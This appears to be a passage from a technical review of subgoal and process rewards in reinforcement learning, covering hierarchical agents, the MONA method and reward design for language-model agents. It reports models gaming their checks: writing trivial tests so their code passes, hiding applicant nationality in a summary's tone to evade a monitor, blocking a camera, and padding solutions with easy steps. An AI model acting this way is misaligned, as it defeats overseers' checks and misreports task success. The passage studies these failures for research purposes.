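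A stricter check can reverse that gap. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a vision-language model to label 16-frame videos as successes or failures. When asked for a simple yes or no, the model labelled too many failures as successes. Accepting a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors in 40 hand-labelled attempts. If a stricter camera accepted 80% of the arm's honest attempts and 30% of its tricks, a larger κ would favour the honest attempts. However, a test on 40 existing attempts cannot show how accurate the check will be after an agent has trained against it for a long time.

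### How close counts as reached

In continuous spaces, an agent will practically never match a subgoal exactly, so designers count the subgoal as reached if the agent comes within some distance of it. The bonus is the same anywhere within that distance. With a tolerance of 10 cm, a robot gripper that stops 9 cm from the cup receives all of κ, and increasing κ does not reward it for moving closer.

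Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed tolerance can be too strict early in training and too loose later in the same run. At first, the low-level policy may be too imprecise to ever get close enough to the subgoal to earn a reward. Later, it gets within the same distance easily, and the reward gives it no incentive to become more precise.

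To fix this, they set the tolerance from recent results. The agent stores how far it was from its subgoal at the end of each of the last 1,000 subtasks. If the designer picks the 0.1 quantile, the new tolerance is the distance within which the closest tenth of those attempts ended. The agent does this separately for each coordinate, and an attempt has to meet all the tolerances. The tolerances shrink as the policy improves.

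Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this with two existing hierarchical methods in four control tasks. In one task, a ship that cannot brake has to reach a drawbridge just as it opens. The table gives the average success rate of one of the methods, HAC, on this task at the end of training. The adaptive rule uses the starting tolerance only until the agent has stored enough results.

| Starting tolerance, relative to the original setting | Fixed | Adaptive, 0.1 quantile | Adaptive, 0.5 quantile |
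|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 60.1% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 98.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 92.6% | 19.9% |

With a fixed tolerance, changing only the definition of success moved the result from almost complete failure to almost complete success. The adaptive rule removed most of this sensitivity, but only with the right quantile, which differed between tasks. Results also varied widely between runs in the harder tasks.

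An adaptive tolerance is better suited to learning than to providing a guarantee. It tightens whenever the agent improves, which keeps the success rate low by design. Yan and Lipton's threshold C instead requires a fixed subgoal that the low-level policy can reach every time.

Both methods in the study also penalise the high-level policy when a test shows that the low level cannot reach the chosen subgoal. According to Bortkiewicz and colleagues, a common cause of failure is a poor balance between this penalty and the task reward. The high level then picks subgoals that are easy to reach but bring the task no closer to completion, because reachability outweighs the task reward in its choices. They report that only a narrow range of penalties avoids this.

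### What Yan and Lipton ask of raters

For an essay, no distance measures whether the text now contains "an argument using X". Yan and Lipton's preference version relies on people, who compare pairs of short stretches instead of whole episodes. Each stretch has a score, which is its task reward plus κ if it ends on the subgoal. The probability that a rater prefers the first stretch is

σ(score of the first − score of the second), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

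Raters are thus more consistent when the difference is larger. They prefer a stretch that is ahead by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by 10 more than 99.99% of the time.

In this version, κ describes how much weight raters give to the subgoal. The designer does not set κ, and the algorithm has to estimate it from the raters' choices. Yan and Lipton assume that instructions to the raters can raise κ above any chosen threshold, and they again choose the larger of 2·H_h·H_l and C.

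This is a difficult requirement for raters to meet. Suppose κ = 100, and a rater compares a stretch that reaches the subgoal but earns nothing else with one that misses it but earns the maximum of 10. The first scores 90 higher, so the rater must choose the second with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹. The same rater must still show ordinary uncertainty between two stretches that both reach the subgoal and differ by 1 in task reward.

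Real raters misread things. Suppose they choose the wrong stretch 5% of the time when one arrives, the other misses, and both earn the same task reward. The weight that best explains these choices is

ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9

With an error rate of 1%, the estimated weight on the subgoal reward is about 4.6. Stronger instructions cannot raise the estimate to 100 unless they also remove nearly every mistake. With a weight of 2.9, the low-level policy would choose 3 more units of task reward over reaching its subgoal. The 1/κ term in Yan and Lipton's error bound is also 34 times as large at a weight of 2.9 as at 100.

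Raters who follow the instruction too well cause a different problem. If they choose the arriving stretch every time, a larger κ always fits their choices better, so the estimate rises to whatever limit the algorithm imposes. Weights of 100 and 6,000 fit the data almost equally well, although the low-level policy may take different routes at the two values. Raters may also stop caring about quality once both stretches arrive. They then choose at random between a well-written argument and a clumsy one, which shrinks the estimated task reward towards zero and makes the subgoal count for even more in comparison.

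Where a program can check exactly whether the agent reached the subgoal, the designer could avoid this problem by setting κ by hand and using raters only to learn the task reward. In the essay example, however, a rater does the checking, so a paragraph that only seems to use X would benefit from a high κ, just as the cup in front of the camera does.

### When raters choose by what comes next

People who judge a short stretch of behavior may also consider what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier kind of ice cream.

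Marklund and colleagues model such choices by giving each stretch the score

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_(T−1)) + V\*(s_T)

This is the reward along the way plus V\*, the value of the state where the stretch ends. The usual method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people add up only the immediate rewards, so it counts V\* as part of the reward too.

Their Theorem 2 describes the extreme case, in which raters compare pairs of single moves that start in the same state, the comparisons link all the states directly or through other states, and the data is unlimited. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. This is because, when the two moves lead to s and s′, the rater's choice depends on V\*(s) − V\*(s′), while the learner models it as depending on r̂(s) − r̂(s′). To match the choices, r̂ has to differ between states by exactly as much as V\* does.

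Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, in which an agent can wait at a subgoal forever instead of moving on to the goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward does exactly that whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15, a goal reward M of 1.08 is enough to trap the agent at the subgoal. With the earlier values and M = 20, the agent receives a learned reward of 16.76 for every step at the subgoal, compared with an average of about 2.1 if it keeps moving. The earlier result about slight conflation needed a large M and a small ε, but here the learner mistakes all of the value for reward, so the trap occurs under much weaker conditions.

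Longer stretches contain more real reward, so the learned reward becomes a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but their theorem covers only single moves. They also assume a model of how people choose, although they cite several experiments in which people's feedback reflected both the goal and how to reach it.

This habit is partly useful in Yan and Lipton's raters. A rater who compares two complete subtasks and considers what comes next supplies the value of the end state, for which κ is only a substitute. The habit does harm when the learner turns that value into a reward that the agent can collect at every step.

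### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept that overseers judge by foresight and change how the agent uses their judgement. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state the agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards on later steps do not count, so the agent gains nothing now from preparing a trick that pays off later.

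In the three-state example, this removes the trap. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state. At the subgoal, approval is 16.76 for staying and 18.88 for moving on, so the agent moves on. Staying was attractive only because the agent could add up 16.76 over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent trained this way is optimal if approval equals the true value of what follows under the best policy. If approval reflects what follows under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

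MONA was tested in three settings designed to encourage an agent to use tricks that take more than one step. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to run against those tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to consider how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model received a lower training reward, but its code did better on separate, reliable tests. Both models were trained with the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code influenced how the model learned to write tests.

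In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The "correct" answers matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

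The third was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The camera is a faulty check of the kind described above, except that the agent has to disable it first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for agents with neural networks, using the original team's published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

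The MONA agent's approval in that experiment came from calculating the ideal policy's values, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent this unskilled has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

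Approval has to come from the overseer's own prediction, because basing it on actual outcomes would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model completed the episode. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned.

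MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. If the arm can fool the camera in one action, it still earns the bonus of κ. In the programming setting, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a penalty on long code was needed to discourage this. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, argued that overseers can detect such tricks more easily because an agent can do less in one step than in ten. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would rate them as highly as good ones. Lindner replied that the judge probably also favoured more thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So although MONA removed the reward for making the tests easy, the model's incentive to write good ones may have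 come from the judge.

Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can imagine the future wrongly. The agent then learns to take actions whose consequences only look good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action.

Yan and Lipton's low-level policies are already partly short-sighted, as in MONA. Each one maximises reward only within its own subtask, so it gains nothing from tampering with a later subtask's check. But it can still use all H_l steps of its subtask to find a way to pass its own check without reaching the subgoal, and the high-level policy plans across the whole episode.

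An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the grid, agents trained without approval had to look further ahead to solve the task, and agents trained with inaccurate approval also did better with a longer horizon. But looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but proposed it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

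## Subgoal rewards in training language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that browse websites, use software or carry out household tasks in a simulation. A task can take dozens of steps, and often the only task reward is the outcome reward, which is given at the end and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. To show the model which steps were useful, developers add process rewards for individual steps, for example when the agent reaches a milestone or a second model judges a step to be good.

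The simplest way to combine the two is to add them up over an attempt with K steps:

total reward = R + α × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

Here R is the outcome reward, r_k is the process reward for step k, and α is the weight on the process rewards. α has much the same role as κ in a hierarchical agent. But a language model is usually trained as a single agent on the whole sum, so if α is too large, the process rewards can dominate the plan as well as the individual steps.

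### Repeating easy steps

Early evidence of this problem came from models trained to solve mathematics problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for correct answers and added scores from a process reward model, a second model that judges each step of a solution. Adding these scores could fail to improve the trained model, or even make it worse than one rewarded only for correct answers. Some models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps because each repetition earned another good score.

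As with other repeatable rewards, a small weight does not prevent step rewards from exceeding the task reward. If an easy step scores 0.9 and the weight α is 0.02, 56 such steps add just over 1, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so an extra step can never add reward. The other remedy, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. If s_k is the score of step k and s_n is the last score, the rewards from step k onwards add up to

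(s_k − s_(k+1)) + (s_(k+1) − s_(k+2)) + … + s_n = s_k

The later scores cancel out, much as in potential-based shaping, so padding a solution with easy steps earns no extra reward. Training with these changes improved all the models tested, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attributed the problem to summing the rewards. Their method, PURE, values a step by the lowest process reward from that point on. If the remaining steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their sum is 1.9 and their minimum is 0.2. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.9 but leave the minimum at 0.2. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum did about as well as training with rewards for correct answers, in roughly 30% of the training steps.

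The minimum can also be exploited. Leaving out a weak step can raise it, while adding a step never can, so an answer with almost no reasoning may score well. An outcome reward helps prevent this. Cheng and colleagues' best model also received a reward for correct answers on about a tenth of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

### Turning up the weight on milestones

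A more direct test of α comes from web browsing. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each task into milestones. To find the total of an invoice, for example, the agent has to open the invoice section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total. A neural network then learns to estimate the agent's progress P, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. When the agent moves from state s to s′, it receives

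r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 if the agent completes the task on that step and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the changes in P add up to at most 1, so the milestone reward cannot exceed α in one attempt, however often the agent repeats a milestone.

Wang and colleagues tried five weights and measured how many tasks the trained agent completed:

| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
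| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

A moderate milestone reward raised the success rate, while a large one lowered it below that of an agent with none. The reported percentages correspond to 60 of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks completed with a moderate reward (α = 0.3), 51 with none (α = 0) and 42 with a large one (α = 0.8). The 18-task gap between the moderate and large rewards is probably not just chance, but the 9-task gap between the large reward and none easily could be, so the evidence that a large reward is worse than none is weaker.

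A weight of 0.8 can do harm even though the full milestone reward is then smaller than the reward for success. During training the agent succeeds only some of the time, and the algorithm in effect compares average rewards. Suppose one policy completes 36% of tasks and reaches 60% progress on average, while another completes 30% and reaches 75%. At α = 0.3 the first policy scores 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 and the second scores 0.30 + 0.225 = 0.525. At α = 0.5 they score 0.66 and 0.675, so the policy that completes fewer tasks scores higher.

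Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that at high weights the agent overfits to milestone progress. However, their comparison reports only success rates. A larger weight also magnifies any errors in the estimates of P, which could reduce success even if the agent makes no more progress on milestones.

They also argue that the milestone reward does not bias the agent away from completing the task, because the network that predicts success learns from outcomes alone. This argument is weak, because the policy itself learns from a signal that includes the milestone reward. One part of that signal is

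r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)] + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the predicted chance of success. In exact potential-based shaping, the value estimates would also account for the shaping reward, and the potentials would cancel, leaving r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V covers only the task, so the milestone term remains. An action that raises the estimated progress gets credit even if it does not make success any more likely.

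How much this matters depends on how well the milestones match the task. When Wang and colleagues checked a set of attempts, 79% of those that completed every milestone also completed the task. Only 60% of successful attempts completed every milestone, because the agent sometimes found another way to complete the task. The network that estimates P also learned only from successful attempts, so it has to extrapolate when an attempt is going wrong.

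The open model Gemma 3 12B completed 6.4% of tasks before training, 30.9% after learning from demonstrations, and 43.0% after several rounds of reinforcement learning with milestones and α = 0.3. WebRL, an earlier method without milestones, reached 35.1% with the same model, and the new method reached about the same rate when Wang and colleagues removed the milestone reward.

The agent also got stuck midway less often, in about 21% of attempts compared with 33% after it had learned from demonstrations. But it more often stopped with a wrong result, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this in all their trained agents, so the milestones may not be responsible. They suggest that training rewards the agent for finishing, and that the model judging success often checks whether the agent reached the right page without checking its answer.

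For future work, they propose withdrawing the milestone reward gradually during training, as Moonshot did with the extra rewards for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator.

### What a failed attempt can earn

Under a plain milestone bonus, an agent can fail the task and still collect most of the process reward. Two other designs avoid this. One uses only penalties, and the other makes the sign of the process reward depend on the outcome.

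Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, trained a model that sets its own subgoals, such as finding the first of two toilet rolls, and decides for itself when it has reached them. A bonus for each completed subgoal would be risky in this design, because the model could set trivial subgoals and declare them complete. Diao and colleagues therefore give no reward for reaching a subgoal. Each step receives the score

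S = R + process penalties

where R is 10 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model loses 0.1 for each of the following faults:

- The subgoal mentions no object or place that exists in the environment.
- The subgoal ends with an error message, in an attempt that otherwise succeeds.
- The model repeats an action and gets the same result for the third time within a subgoal.
- The output lacks the required format.

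Even a step with all four faults would lose only 0.4, so every step of a successful attempt scores at least 9.6, and no step of a failed attempt scores above 0. The penalties don't build up over an attempt, because each step has its own score.

The model could still manipulate this design by announcing a new subgoal before the third repetition of an action, which would restart the count and avoid the penalty. But it would gain very little compared with the reward for completing the task.

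*AttnSR* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the process reward for step k is

β × C × (R − R̄) × p_k

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the outcome reward, between 0 and 1, and R̄ is its running average over recent training.
- p_k is the share assigned to step k. The shares of all steps before the last add up to 1.
- C is a measure of confidence in these shares, between 0 and 1.
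- β is the weight, set to 0.25.

The shares come from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier part of the text. A step gets a larger share if later steps drew on it heavily. Heavy attention to a step shows that the model used information from it, but not that the step helped the model succeed, as *AttnSR* acknowledges. The outcome determines whether the steps earn a reward or a penalty.

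Over a whole attempt, the process rewards add up to βC(R − R̄), whose magnitude never exceeds 0.25, however many steps the attempt has. If the average outcome is 0.6, a successful attempt gains at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, while a failed one loses up to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. When the outcome is either success or failure, process rewards therefore cannot make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.

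Subgoal rewards can change how attempts rank when outcomes have intermediate values. For example, with an average of 0.5, an attempt that scores 0.70 on the task with full confidence receives a total of 0.75, while a better attempt that scores 0.72 with zero confidence receives only 0.72.

This could happen in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for buying a product that meets some of the requirements. The method raised the success rate there from 40.2% to 41.0% but lowered the average score from 70.7% to 69.7%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are not evidence that the process rewards did harm.

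The method did much better in ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, where it raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%. Of the 274 tasks, the agent with process rewards completed 20 that the other agent failed, and failed 4 that the other agent completed. This is strong evidence that the agent with process rewards was better, but each method had only one training run, so another run might give a different gap.

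### How rescaling changes the weight

The size of a process reward can be misleading because many training algorithms rescale rewards before using them. In GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, the agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the average score across these attempts from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

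In the design by Diao and colleagues, this greatly changes the influence of a penalty. If half the steps in a group belong to successful attempts and half to failed ones, the scores are close to 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 5. A penalty of 0.1 then lowers a step's rescaled score by only 0.02.

Now suppose that every attempt succeeds and one step in ten has a penalty of 0.1. The average score is 9.99 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the penalty lowers the rescaled score by 3.3, more than 160 times as much as before. Because every attempt in this group has the same outcome, the model can learn only from the penalties.

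When every attempt in a group succeeds, subgoal rewards are mostly useful, because the model learns to avoid mistakes in tasks it can already do. When every attempt fails, the model learns to make fewer obvious mistakes in attempts that still fail. That may help it succeed later, but the outcome reward has no influence on what it learns from that group.

Diao and colleagues compared penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The 0.2 penalty improved early results but made later training less stable, while 0.05 did slightly worse than 0.1. These differences are difficult to interpret because penalty size matters mainly in groups with mixed outcomes, where the penalties have little influence. If all attempts in a group have the same outcome, doubling every penalty also doubles the standard deviation, so the rescaled scores stay the same.

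Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, identified a similar problem and changed the rescaling to limit it. Their method extends GraphGPO, which combines several attempts at a task into a map of states and gives a step more credit the closer it brings the agent to a successful end. MileGPO adds a correction for milestones, which are states that successful attempts passed through, and for traps, which are states that only failed attempts visited, either in several attempts or repeatedly in one. The credit for a step is

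c × γ^d + c × λ × (δ⁺ − δ⁻)

where d is the distance from the new state to the successful end, c sets the overall scale, and γ is between 0 and 1. The terms δ⁺ and δ⁻ measure how much closer the step brings the agent to a milestone and to a trap. The weight λ sets the size of the correction.

The algorithm then compares actions that start from the same state. Under GraphGPO, 54.4% of pairs of such actions in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop have equal credit. If a correction adds 0.01 to the credit of one action in an equal pair and subtracts 0.01 from the other, rescaling turns these differences into +1 and −1, the same values it would give if one action were far better. Lowering λ would not help, because rescaling would enlarge the smaller correction to the same size.

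Qian and colleagues therefore rescale the credit twice, once without the correction and once with it, and use a second weight η to combine the results. Their formula is equivalent to

(1 − η) × rescaled credit without correction + η × rescaled credit with correction

In the tied example, the two actions now receive +η and −η, so the designer can control how much the milestones count by changing η. If there are only two actions and their original credit differs, keeping η below 0.5 also prevents the milestones from reversing the actions' order. The algorithm separately adds credit for the result of the whole attempt.

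Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, also rescale the two rewards separately, but give them equal weight. Their method, iStar, trains a second model on pairs of better and worse attempts. The reward for an action is

0.05 × log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous policy)

An action therefore earns a positive reward if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the agent did. As the agent chooses the action more often, the ratio of these probabilities falls and the action earns less, unless the second model's probability rises enough to compensate. This should make it harder for the agent to keep collecting reward from one easy step.

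The algorithm rescales the outcome rewards and the step rewards, then combines them as

outcome advantage + α × step advantage, with α = 1

An advantage measures how much better than average an attempt or step was. Suppose half the attempts succeed, so each successful attempt has an outcome advantage of 1. If a step in a successful attempt has a step advantage of −1.5, the two advantages sum to −0.5, and the algorithm makes that step less likely even though the attempt succeeded. The raw step rewards may be tiny, but after rescaling they can outweigh the outcome for individual steps.

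Liu and colleagues did not report results for other values of α, but they compared combining the rewards before and after rescaling. In WebShop, an agent trained only on outcomes had a success rate of 76.6%. Adding the step rewards before rescaling raised it to 81.3%, and adding them after rescaling raised it to 89.1%. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, the three rates were 85.9%, 88.3% and 93.0%. Each figure comes from a single run.

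They conclude that credit for a step should depend on final success, so that the agent cannot exploit the step rewards. But their formula adds the two advantages instead of multiplying them, so a good step in a failed attempt can still receive positive credit. Adding the rewards first may have worked less well simply because it can obscure which step deserved the credit.

Over three runs, iStar raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% in Sokoban. In the hard scenarios of a social conversation test, it raised scores on a ten-point scale from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points.

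### Rewarding the wrong steps

A process reward of a suitable size can still do harm if it goes to the wrong steps. Qian and colleagues' results show this most clearly, because they removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No milestones (GraphGPO) | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| All milestones and traps count equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
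| Weighted by reliability and checked locally | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The agent did slightly worse when all milestones counted equally than when it had no milestones. The difference is within the normal variation between test runs in WebShop but exceeds it in ALFWorld. The two versions did equally well on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, so equally weighted milestones seem to have hurt mainly on unfamiliar ones.

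This is probably because successful attempts pass through many states that have little to do with their success. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and three successful attempts and one failed attempt visit a certain state. Attempts that visit the state succeed 75% of the time, compared with 50% overall, so it may be a useful milestone. A hallway that all eight attempts pass through appears in every success but does not help predict which attempts will succeed.

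The reliability weight partly accounts for this by comparing these success rates. But it also favours states that appear in many successful attempts or connect to many other states, so the hallway can still get a high weight. The local check therefore tests whether the step into the milestone brings the agent closer to the goal and whether it succeeds more often than other actions from the same state.

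MileGPO gives credit for moving towards a milestone but takes none away for moving back. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because of a similar imbalance. The risk is smaller with MileGPO because it compares each step with other actions from the same state and does not add up milestone credit over an attempt, so an agent cannot accumulate credit by going back and forth. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not potential-based shaping, so it lacks the guarantee that such shaping provides.

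*AttnSR* also tested a version that kept the same limit on the process reward but distributed it differently. This version gave later steps steadily larger shares instead of using attention, and it left out the confidence measure. Its final success rate in ALFWorld was 92.3%, compared with 91.2% without process rewards and 97.1% with the full method.

Earlier in training, this simpler version did much worse than the agent without process rewards. After two of the four passes through the training tasks, it completed 59.9% of the test tasks, compared with 69.3% for the agent without process rewards. After three, the figures were 79.2% and 89.4%. The process reward slowed learning even though the limit of 0.25 prevented a failed attempt from outscoring a successful one. Because the test changed both the shares and the confidence measure, it cannot show how much of the difference came from attention.

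The step rewards built into a game are not necessarily better. Sokoban gives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off, and −0.1 for each move. When Liu and colleagues used these rewards in place of the learned ones, success rose only from 85.9% to 87.5%. A box on a target may block the way for the next box, so the reward can encourage a move that the agent later has to undo.

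### Milestones without a hierarchy

Of these five systems, only the one by Diao and colleagues is clearly hierarchical. Its agent chooses a subgoal and then takes several actions to reach it, but a single model does both and learns from a single score. The other four each train one policy and use milestones or step scores only to give it more detailed feedback.

| System | Weight or limit on the process reward | What the experiments varied | Success rate, compared with a similar method |
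|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | α = 0.3 | The weight, from 0 to 0.8 | WebArena-Lite: 43.0%, up from 35.1% |
| Diao and colleagues | Penalties of 0.1, with 10 for success | The size of the penalties, and whether to use them | ALFWorld: 96.1%, up from 90.3% without process penalties |
| Liu and colleagues | α = 1 after rescaling | Combining rewards before or after rescaling | WebShop: 86.5%, up from 77.4% |
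| Qian and colleagues | λ before rescaling, η after it | Reliability weights and local checks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks: 94.6%, up from 91.5% |
| *AttnSR* | At most 0.25 per attempt | How to divide the reward among steps | ALFWorld: 97.1%, up from 91.2% |

The success rates do not rank the five systems, because they come from different models, tasks and amounts of training.

None of these designs has the separation that protects the high level in MAXQ or in Yan and Lipton's method. In Diao and colleagues' system, a penalty for repeating an action also affects how the model learns to choose subgoals, because the algorithm trains the model's whole output together. The small penalties and large success reward limit this effect, but the model has no separate estimate of a subgoal's value to the task.

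Their results also suggest that subgoals can be useful even when the agent receives no reward for them. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full system completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.3% without the process penalties and 73.9% without subgoals. Removing the subgoals also made the model work from its full history instead of a short summary of each finished subgoal, so some of the loss may come from the longer text.

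Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit without further training. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals and had it review its progress at each step, which raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.0% to 32.1%. This method involved no subgoal reward that could dominate the task reward.

### Tracking milestones and success together

All five papers mainly report success rates or task scores, which cannot show whether an agent gave up success to collect process rewards. Testing this requires varying the weight on the process rewards and recording both milestones and success in the same runs.

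Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this by varying α, the weight on the milestone reward. At the weight they chose, the agent completed more milestones as its success rate rose. They report no milestone counts for the higher weights, where success fell. If the agent completed more milestones at α = 0.8 than at α = 0.3, the milestone reward had probably come to dominate the task reward. If it completed fewer milestones as well as fewer tasks, unstable training or errors in the progress estimates would be a better explanation.

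Liu and colleagues plotted the step and outcome rewards during training, but only for α = 1. The step reward rose first, especially in Sokoban, and the outcome reward followed, while attempts became shorter. One would expect the opposite from an agent that repeats easy steps for reward. However, the step reward depends on two models that change during training, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that the agent reached more milestones.

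A fair test would therefore count milestones with a check that is separate from the reward. Otherwise, an agent that had learned to inflate the progress estimate would appear to make more progress. Wang and colleagues already have most of what such a test needs, because their system uses one model to check individual milestones and another to estimate overall progress. They could repeat the comparison of weights and have people verify a sample of the milestones at each weight.
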